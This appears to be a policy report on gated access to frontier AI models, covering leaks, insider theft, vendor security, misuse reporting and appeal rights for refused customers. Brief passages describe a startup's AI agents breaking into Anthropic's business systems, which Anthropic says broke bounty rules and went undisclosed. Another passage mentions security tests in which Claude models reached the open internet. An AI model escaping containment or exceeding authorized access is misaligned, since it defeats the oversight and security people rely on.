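### Two weeks with Mythos Preview

Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a group of unauthorized users had gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. The group collected information about unreleased AI models in a private Discord channel. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had some access through that job. The group combined this access with knowledge of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier taken from the AI training start-up Mercor, according to Bloomberg's account as relayed in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users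 gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the members could guess the new model's web address because Anthropic's addresses for its models follow a pattern.

A guessed address shouldn't be enough to open a restricted model. Guessing presumably worked because the contractor's login was also valid for models the contractor's job didn't require.

Anthropic confirmed much less than Bloomberg reported. It said it was investigating a claim of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model* adds that the company had found no evidence of activity beyond its vendors or of any effect on its own systems. The rest of the story comes from what the group told Bloomberg. Its members provided screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that they had access but not of what they did with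 it. They said they were "building simple websites", according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*. One member also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

The group could still use the model when Bloomberg published, so the access lasted at least two weeks. If its members were telling the truth, Anthropic was lucky, because a criminal group could have spent that time developing exploits. The Next Web reports that Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked the model in the evening for ways to take over a computer remotely, and had working exploits by morning.

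David Lindner, chief information security officer of the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. A small risk per person becomes a large one across thousands of people, as with LLaMA's approved researchers. If each of 5,000 people has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is 39 per cent. Lindner also said China must already have breached the model but gave no evidence. The fact that a contractor's acquaintances got in doesn't show that a state did, though a state could have made the same guess.

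The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks, reportedly had no access during the two weeks that hobbyists did. Tech Brew cites an Axios report that Anthropic had left CISA out of Glasswing, while the NSA was already using the model. Looser controls wouldn't have helped CISA, which needed an invitation.

### Linwei Ding and Google's chip secrets

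Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account, according to *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office. The pages described the chips, network hardware and software that Google uses to train large models, but prosecutors didn't charge him with taking model weights. During the same period, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of one Chinese company and was founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

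eSecurity Planet's *Former Google Engineer Convicted in AI Trade Secret Theft Case* reports that the engineer used his authorized access to take the files. The 2024 indictment alleged that he avoided detection in part by pasting text from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, saving the notes as PDFs and then uploading them.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The trade-secret counts stood, though the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal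 After IP Theft Trial*.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that he was also fined $25,000, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives the fine as $2,500. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

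Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years in prison. Peter Williams, who sold his employer's exploits to a Russian broker, got more than seven years, and Jack Teixeira got 15 for leaking classified documents. Judges weigh the facts of each case, so one short prison term doesn't set the standard punishment for AI theft. Still, an employee tempted to copy a company's AI secrets has less to fear than someone with a security clearance, so a developer should rely less on the threat of prison than a government does.

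### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors allege that an engineer, a Saudi national, had put it there about two days earlier. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports that he had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and that OpenAI found the recorder's contents were encrypted.

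ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes how OpenAI added a camera to the room, which had none when someone planted the device. The camera filmed an engineer entering on a later date and checking behind the television. Other footage showed him near the room about six times in September, though he was not authorized to use it. The complaint also alleges that he used a workplace software tool to ask about meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars, and that he left a bag in another room with his wallet, his identification and a second recorder inside.

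The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him. He is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, and the complaint gives no motive. He has pleaded not guilty, according to *Подозреваемый в прослушке офиса OpenAI в США не признает себя виновным* (2026), from the Russian news agency РИА Новости.

OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. A recorder couldn't have captured the weights, but it could have captured research ideas or details of who was about to get access to which model. Agencies would hold such discussions in a secured room. OpenAI's staff found the device quickly, but they haven't described a search, so they may have found it by chance, which isn't a reliable safeguard.

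### Cathedral's agents in Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, Cathedral, a startup founded to build AI for American military cyber operations, told Anthropic that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems. The agents had been running for less than 12 hours under Anthropic's bug bounty scheme and got in through commercial software that Anthropic uses for administration and sales. Cathedral was founded by former employees of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. It launched with $160 million in funding and a valuation of $1.4 billion, according to the OECD's *AI Military Cyber Startup Cathedral Launched with $1.4 Billion Valuation* (2026).

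| | What the two companies report |
|---|---|
| Reached | Meeting records, salaries, job offers, Slack messages about advanced models, some business contacts, basic user account records |
| Not reached | Users' messages to Claude, Claude's answers, source code, weights |

*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that draws on a Washington Post story, reports that the AI startup Cathedral says it broke into Anthropic's internal systems within 12 hours. Anthropic says that Cathedral first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless Cathedral counted only from when it turned to the suppliers' software.

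The companies also disagree about what the break-in means. Cathedral called it a wake-up call for American business, because ordinary weaknesses in office software had exposed one of the country's most advanced companies. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, broken some of the bounty scheme's rules and not disclosed everything it did. Cathedral said it had kept its data access to a minimum, in line with good research practice. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it blocked the access the same day. Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

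Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic depends on customers trusting its security, so both have a commercial interest in how the incident is described. The most useful opinion comes from Alex Stamos, now chief information security officer at the AI coding company Cognition, who read Cathedral's draft report at the Post's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a serious problem that every company has with outside software, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

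Nothing suggests that Cathedral could have used Mythos 5 or approved itself for Red Team Access. But contact and account records would help an attacker choose which customers to impersonate. Applicants' vetting files would be even more useful, because they name testing teams and describe their work. A developer should store these files separately from its sales and personnel records.

### What stricter vetting could have changed

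| Case | Layer that failed | How it came to light | Would stricter vetting have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Vendor and credential | Journalists | Only vetting of the contractor's staff, and then only perhaps |
| Ding | Person, and the system that monitored uploads | Google looked into his activity around the time he left | Probably not at hiring |
| OpenAI recorder | Person (alleged), and an unguarded room | Staff found the device | Unknown |
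| Cathedral | Vendor's software | Anthropic's monitoring and Cathedral's own report | No |

Stricter checks on customers would not have prevented any of these cases. Even if Anthropic had vetted every Glasswing partner perfectly, the Discord group could still have gained access through a supplier.

Better vetting of employees looks only slightly more promising. Ding began copying files three years after Google hired him. Employees with security clearances have to report outside work and foreign business interests, and a similar rule at Google might have exposed his Chinese company if he had obeyed the rule or Google had searched for the company. But he was only setting up that company in early 2023, when most of his copying was over. An alert on a long series of uploads to a personal account could have stopped him much earlier.

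The Mythos case had a simpler remedy. If Anthropic's servers had checked each request against a list of models the contractor was allowed to use, they would have returned an error even when the group guessed the right address.

According to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four security tests in which Claude models had reached the open internet. The same outside supplier had built all four tests.

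### Approving the supplier's premises and systems

The US government doesn't let a contractor pass secrets to another company on trust. Both need a facility clearance, which despite its name covers the whole company as well as its buildings. The main steps are:

1. A government agency or an already cleared company sponsors the supplier. The supplier can't apply by itself.
2. DCSA, the agency that also investigates individuals, checks who owns the supplier and whether foreigners could control it.
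3. The supplier's senior manager, its security officer and the official responsible for insider threats get personal clearances.
4. If the supplier will keep secrets on its own premises, DCSA separately approves the storage and the computer systems.
5. The supplier reports any loss or suspected compromise, any suspicious approach to its staff, and any important change in its ownership.

A supplier that hires a subcontractor for classified work has to confirm that the subcontractor is cleared too, and give it written instructions on what to protect.

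Facility clearance requires anyone handing over a secret to find out first where it will be kept and who will be responsible for it. AI developers often do not do this with their suppliers, which range from firms that build tests to firms that sell payroll software. Clearance does not prevent every breach. Edward Snowden worked for cleared contractors, and Joshua Schulte stole from the CIA itself.

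An AI developer could sponsor its suppliers in the same way. It would begin with a list of every outside company whose staff or software can reach a restricted model or the systems that decide who may use one. Each supplier would then have to:

- name the employees who need access, and remove them when their work ends
- use separate credentials for each employee, valid only for named models and from approved devices
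- let the developer inspect its systems before receiving any credentials, and once a year afterwards
- apply the same terms to its own subcontractors
- tell the developer within a day or two about a suspected breach

A payroll company doesn't need most of this, as long as its software can't reach anything beyond payroll. The developer should give such software only the permissions it needs to run, and assume that someone will eventually break into it.

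If an inspection takes one specialist 80 hours at $100 an hour, inspecting 100 suppliers once a year would cost $800,000. That is more than the $550,000 assumed earlier for reviewing 500 customer organizations, but a supplier's staff may have wider access than any customer. Small suppliers would struggle with the paperwork, and some useful ones might give up the work. To reduce how much needs inspecting, a developer could offer them accounts on its own locked-down computers.

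### The missing count of misuse

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how many approved users it has caught misusing restricted abilities, or how many it has suspected and cleared. Anthropic's September misuse report describes individual campaigns in detail, but a collection of cases can't give a rate. Without a rate, nobody can tell whether a developer's vetting is too strict or too loose.

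AI companies also have no common duty to report breaches of restricted access. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it covers the theft of weights only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to report serious incidents. A code of practice signed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights. Unauthorized use of a hosted model by hobbyists building websites would clearly fall outside the Californian rule and might well fall outside the European one. In the summer Anthropic promised the US government prompt notice of significant misuse, but the promise doesn't bind other companies or require Anthropic to tell the public or its competitors.

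Other fields with dangerous tools have stricter reporting rules. American defence contractors must generally report a cyberattack that affects sensitive military information within 72 hours, even if the information is unclassified. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must report any theft, loss or release. The Federal Select Agent Program publishes yearly totals of these reports without naming the laboratories, which makes it easier for laboratories to be candid.

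AI developers could publish similar totals for each tier, covering users approved, users suspended and confirmed cases of misuse, along with how long each case took to discover and whether the developer or an outsider discovered it. They should also count breaches through suppliers, since a table covering only approved users would have left out the Mythos case.

Even a report of no cases would be informative if the developer also measured how much misuse its monitoring catches. Let *n* be the number of approved users, *m* the share who misuse their access, and *d* the chance that the developer detects a given misuser. The chance of detecting none is (1 − *md*)^*n*. Setting that to 5 per cent gives the highest rate of misuse that is still reasonably consistent with an empty record:

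*m* ≈ 3 / (*n* × *d*)

If monitoring catches every misuser and has found none among 10,000 users, probably no more than 3 of them are misusing their access. If it catches only one misuser in five, that upper limit rises to 15. Developers could measure the detection rate, *d*, by having trusted customers stage violations, and they could do this now without waiting for a law.

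## Refusal, revocation and who decides

When monitoring flags an approved user, the developer may have to cut off her access before it knows whether she did anything wrong. It will also turn away some honest applicants. The US government gives people who lose a security clearance a detailed way to contest the decision, but Anthropic and OpenAI offer very little recourse.

### Contesting the loss of a clearance

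Suppose an engineer at a defence contractor has run up large debts, and officials want to revoke her clearance. They send her a statement of reasons that lists each allegation, and she has 20 days to answer. She can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, where she may bring a lawyer, call witnesses and question the government's witnesses. If she loses, she has 15 days to appeal to a board of three judges, who look for errors in the decision but accept no new evidence. After a final refusal, she has to wait a year before reapplying.

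Federal employees have similar protections under a 1995 executive order. An agency must give them reasons in as much detail as national security permits, and they can appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. But the agency can suspend their access in the meantime, and its head can withhold a step that would reveal damaging classified information.

Contractors get clearance hearings because of the case of William Greene, an aircraft executive who lost his clearance, and then his job, based on statements from informants he never got to question. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the president had authorized this procedure. President Eisenhower ordered a fairer one the next year.

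Courts rarely examine whether a clearance decision was right. In 1983 the Navy refused a clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, because of his criminal record and past drinking problems, and then dismissed him because his job required one. Egan appealed to the board that reviews dismissals of federal employees. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled five to three that the board could check whether the Navy had followed the required steps, but not whether it was right to distrust him. The majority wrote that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance". It considered the decision a prediction about someone's future behaviour, and said outsiders should leave such predictions to the responsible agency unless Congress says otherwise.

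*Egan* leaves some room for challenges. Later in 1988, the Supreme Court allowed a dismissed CIA employee to bring constitutional claims. Judges can also require agencies to follow certain procedures. Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row* reports that a divided appeals panel required the CIA to let officers it had fired over diversity assignments appeal their dismissals. The government asked the full court to reconsider.

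### Clearances withdrawn as punishment

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of about 50 former officials, most of whom had signed a 2020 letter about Hunter Biden's emails. He later revoked the clearances of political opponents, including Joe Biden and Kamala Harris. In April he revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, who as head of CISA had called the 2020 election secure. He also suspended the clearances of other staff at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company, because Krebs worked there.

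Trump also issued orders against the law firms Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. According to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*, the orders suspended the lawyers' clearances, restricted their access to federal buildings, and required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms. A fifth firm, Paul Weiss, made a deal with the White House to resolve a similar order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Fight DOJ Bid to Revive Orders* (2026).

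The other four sued and won. The Texas Lawbook reports that Judge Loren AliKhan found that the order against Susman Godfrey was illegal retaliation and violated the First Amendment, and that three other judges ruled essentially the same way.

The government appealed, and three judges heard the case on 14 May 2026. The firms' lawyer, Paul Clement, argued that Trump had skipped the usual 13-step analysis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026). The government's lawyer replied that courts can't review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, whatever the reason. He accepted that this would cover revocations based on race, religion or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, as Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al* reports. Judge Neomi Rao questioned whether precedent allowed the court to resolve the clearance dispute (Bloomberg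 Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*).

The four rulings show that judges will act against obvious retaliation. But these orders were unusually easy to challenge because Trump publicly named the firms and described the work he objected to. An official who quietly refused a clearance and gave a vague reason would be much harder to catch.

The US government helps Anthropic review applicants for Specialized Access, so an administration that disliked a security company could advise Anthropic to refuse it, and the company might never learn why. There is no sign that this has happened, but SentinelOne is the kind of company that might apply.

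### What a refused AI customer can do

| | Contractor's clearance | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | A written list of allegations | An email with the decision, but no promise of reasons | No details about the identity checks |
| Chance to respond | A written answer and a hearing | A new application after seven days | Another attempt, if the system offers one |
| Outside appeal | None, though the appeal board is separate from the first judge | None mentioned | None mentioned |
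| Grounds for withdrawal | 13 published guidelines | Activity that violates its policies | Whatever it considers necessary for safety, security or its business |

Anthropic says it can narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees a violation. As of August 2026, OpenAI's terms for organizations let it suspend a customer without a refund, demand more documents or add new conditions even without a violation. The US Constitution's guarantee of due process binds the government, not private companies, so a rejected customer would mostly have to rely on a contract that gives the company the final decision.

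OpenAI's general usage policies mention an internal appeal, but ConductAtlas, a site that summarizes companies' terms, notes that they set no timeline or criteria for it. For Daybreak, OpenAI says its support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

In the OpenAI forum post *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher whom Anthropic had approved immediately reports being unable to pass OpenAI's check. A support agent replied that verification "does not support retries or appeals", though OpenAI now allows some retries. Another user, in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, had Daybreak Blue for more than a month before losing it through a technical fault at OpenAI. He reapplied as instructed but was ineligible, and support staff said they couldn't restore the earlier result. These are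 the users' own accounts, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for refusing them, but neither user could find out what those reasons were.

Anthropic's seven-day wait to reapply is much shorter than a contractor's one-year wait, but a firm that doesn't know what was wrong with its application may submit the same one again.

### Companies, government or a shared body

OpenAI thinks government approval of customers shouldn't become the long-term default. Alex Stamos, who had found no unusual risks in Amazon's research on Fable 5, told reporters that if the administration wanted to beat China, its action against Anthropic was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do" (Winnipeg Free Press). The best argument for leaving decisions to developers is that they know their models and can change a safeguard within hours. But developers earn money from the customers they approve, and they answer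 to shareholders instead of voters.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wants the government to keep enough leverage to slow or halt the release of dangerous abilities. It also wants Congress to set testing standards and make clear who is accountable. Officials have intelligence about attackers that companies lack, and they have the legal power to investigate and prosecute. In principle, voters and courts can hold officials to account.

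In practice, the June executive order provides little accountability:

- It doesn't publicly set out an appeal process, as Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* points out.
- It never defines the "trusted partners" who get early access, as Just Security notes.
- The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

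Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that so much discretion could let officials use the process against companies (The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*).

The government also has its own interest in who gets access. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House asked Anthropic not to offer Mythos to more customers. Officials feared misuse, but also worried that Anthropic wouldn't have enough computing power left to serve the government. Because the government competes with other customers for the same model, its officials shouldn't be the only ones who decide which customers can be trusted.

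RUSI and the Federation of American Scientists favour shared or independent standards. The Federation's *Strengthening EO 14409’s Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment* calls for independent assessment of models and published criteria for trusted partners. Publishing these criteria needn't reveal the secret tests. Tech Policy Press's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but adding a public measure of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether officials will review their model. Chip export controls already use public measures this way.

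The most sensible arrangement is for developers to make the first decision, the government to contribute intelligence, and an independent body to hear appeals. No such body exists yet, and it would need access to confidential evidence from both developers and the government.

### RUSI's three objections

In June 2026 RUSI warned that the current approach leads to fragmentation, exclusion and capture.

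RUSI calls tiered access fragmented because each developer sets its own tiers, and some security researchers don't understand what kind of access they have. It asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what people can do if they are denied access. Companies could reasonably reply that they are still learning, and that a single standard adopted too early could spread one company's mistakes to all of them. This justifies different tiers for different models, but not withholding reasons or appeals.

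RUSI expects sudden cut-offs like the one in June to push other countries towards building their own models or using Chinese ones. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Developers have some good reasons to be cautious about foreign governments, and Anthropic did admit foreign partners to Glasswing. But a company's willingness to serve foreigners doesn't help them when its government forbids it. Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend cloud services in Europe, and AI developers could make a similar promise.

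In RUSI's sense, capture happens when developers negotiate with the government one at a time and let officials shape what they sell. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows the pressure a company can face. After the two disagreed over using Claude for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that a federal judge blocked the label, writing that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". But in September a divided appeals panel in a separate case found that the Pentagon was justified in excluding Claude on security grounds (Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

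A common industry standard would not stop a government determined to punish a company. RUSI accepts that a standard wouldn't remove government pressure, but thinks it would make the pressure easier to resist. This is plausible because a company could point to published rules that its competitors also follow. But developers could capture the standard themselves. One of the venues RUSI suggests, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry association.

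RUSI also expects critics to say that standards take too long. It proposes agreeing on basic disclosures and criteria now and formal standards later.

### Risky uses behind closed doors

Access tiers for customers don't cover what developers do with their own models. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026), Amos Toh of the Brennan Center argues that safeguards must also address risky uses out of public view. The breach of Hugging Face supports this concern, since the OpenAI model responsible was unreleased. Government use can also be hidden, as it is on Anthropic's unmonitored classified service.

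Developers already restrict some internal work, as OpenAI did with Astra in August, but OpenAI wrote the rule it was following and mostly checks its own compliance. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recommends in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that developers publish their policies for internal use and give whistleblowers much stronger protection. These measures would let outsiders learn of violations without seeing the model.

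Holding models back from the public can also make the problem worse. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a large gap between internal and public models concentrates power and leaves society less time to understand what is coming. Developers should weigh these harms when deciding how long to keep a restriction.

### The advantage for large firms and insiders

Tiers also favour organizations that already have money and credentials. A listed company seeking Red Team Access for an in-house team can use the cybersecurity section of its annual report, which it has to publish anyway, as proof that it has a security programme. A small private company might need to pay for a security certificate or show that it has run a paid bug bounty scheme for at least a year. If an OpenAI setting doesn't work, a large customer can ask its account team, while an individual has to rely on the support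 desk.

RUSI observes that early access can protect a company from competitors and help it win government contracts. A security firm with Mythos can find flaws that its rivals miss, build a better record, and use that record to apply for access to the next model.

Some of the advantage large applicants have is justified, since a large software maker's repairs protect more people. To help smaller applicants, developers could accept references from organizations that depend on a small firm's work, and set aside reviewers for applicants without an account manager.

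### A minimum procedure

A fair programme would need at least five things:

1. **Published criteria.** The developer should state what evidence each tier requires and what conduct ends access. Anthropic already does much of this.
2. **Reasons.** A refusal should name the requirement the applicant failed to meet. Telling a firm that its certificate doesn't match the issuer's register helps an honest applicant correct a mistake and reveals little about how the developer detects fraud.
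3. **A deadline.** If the developer misses it, a named manager should take over the case. Automatic approval would reward attackers who flooded the queue with applications.
4. **An independent appeal.** Three people who had no part in the refusal should decide within two weeks, and at least two should come from outside the company. They should be able to see evidence that the applicant can't. Several developers could share one panel.
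5. **Emergency suspension with later review.** The developer should be able to cut off a suspicious account immediately, but should give reasons within two days and complete a review within seven. If it can't justify the suspension by then, it should restore access.

When the government orders a restriction, it should follow the same rules, and a court should hear the appeal. Congress would probably have to require this, because the export control law that Commerce used in June limits judicial review.

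Appeals needn't cost much. In the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, reviewers wrongly rejected 25 defenders and correctly rejected about six attackers over two rounds. If all of them appealed, and each case took 20 hours at $100 an hour, the appeals would cost about $63,000. If the appeal panel were as accurate as the earlier reviewers, and its mistakes were unrelated to theirs, it would admit about 24 of the defenders and, on average, 1.3 of the attackers. That seems acceptable for Defense Access. For Specialized Access, where one attacker could do far more damage, the panel should overturn a refusal only if the applicant provides new evidence or shows that the developer made a clear error.
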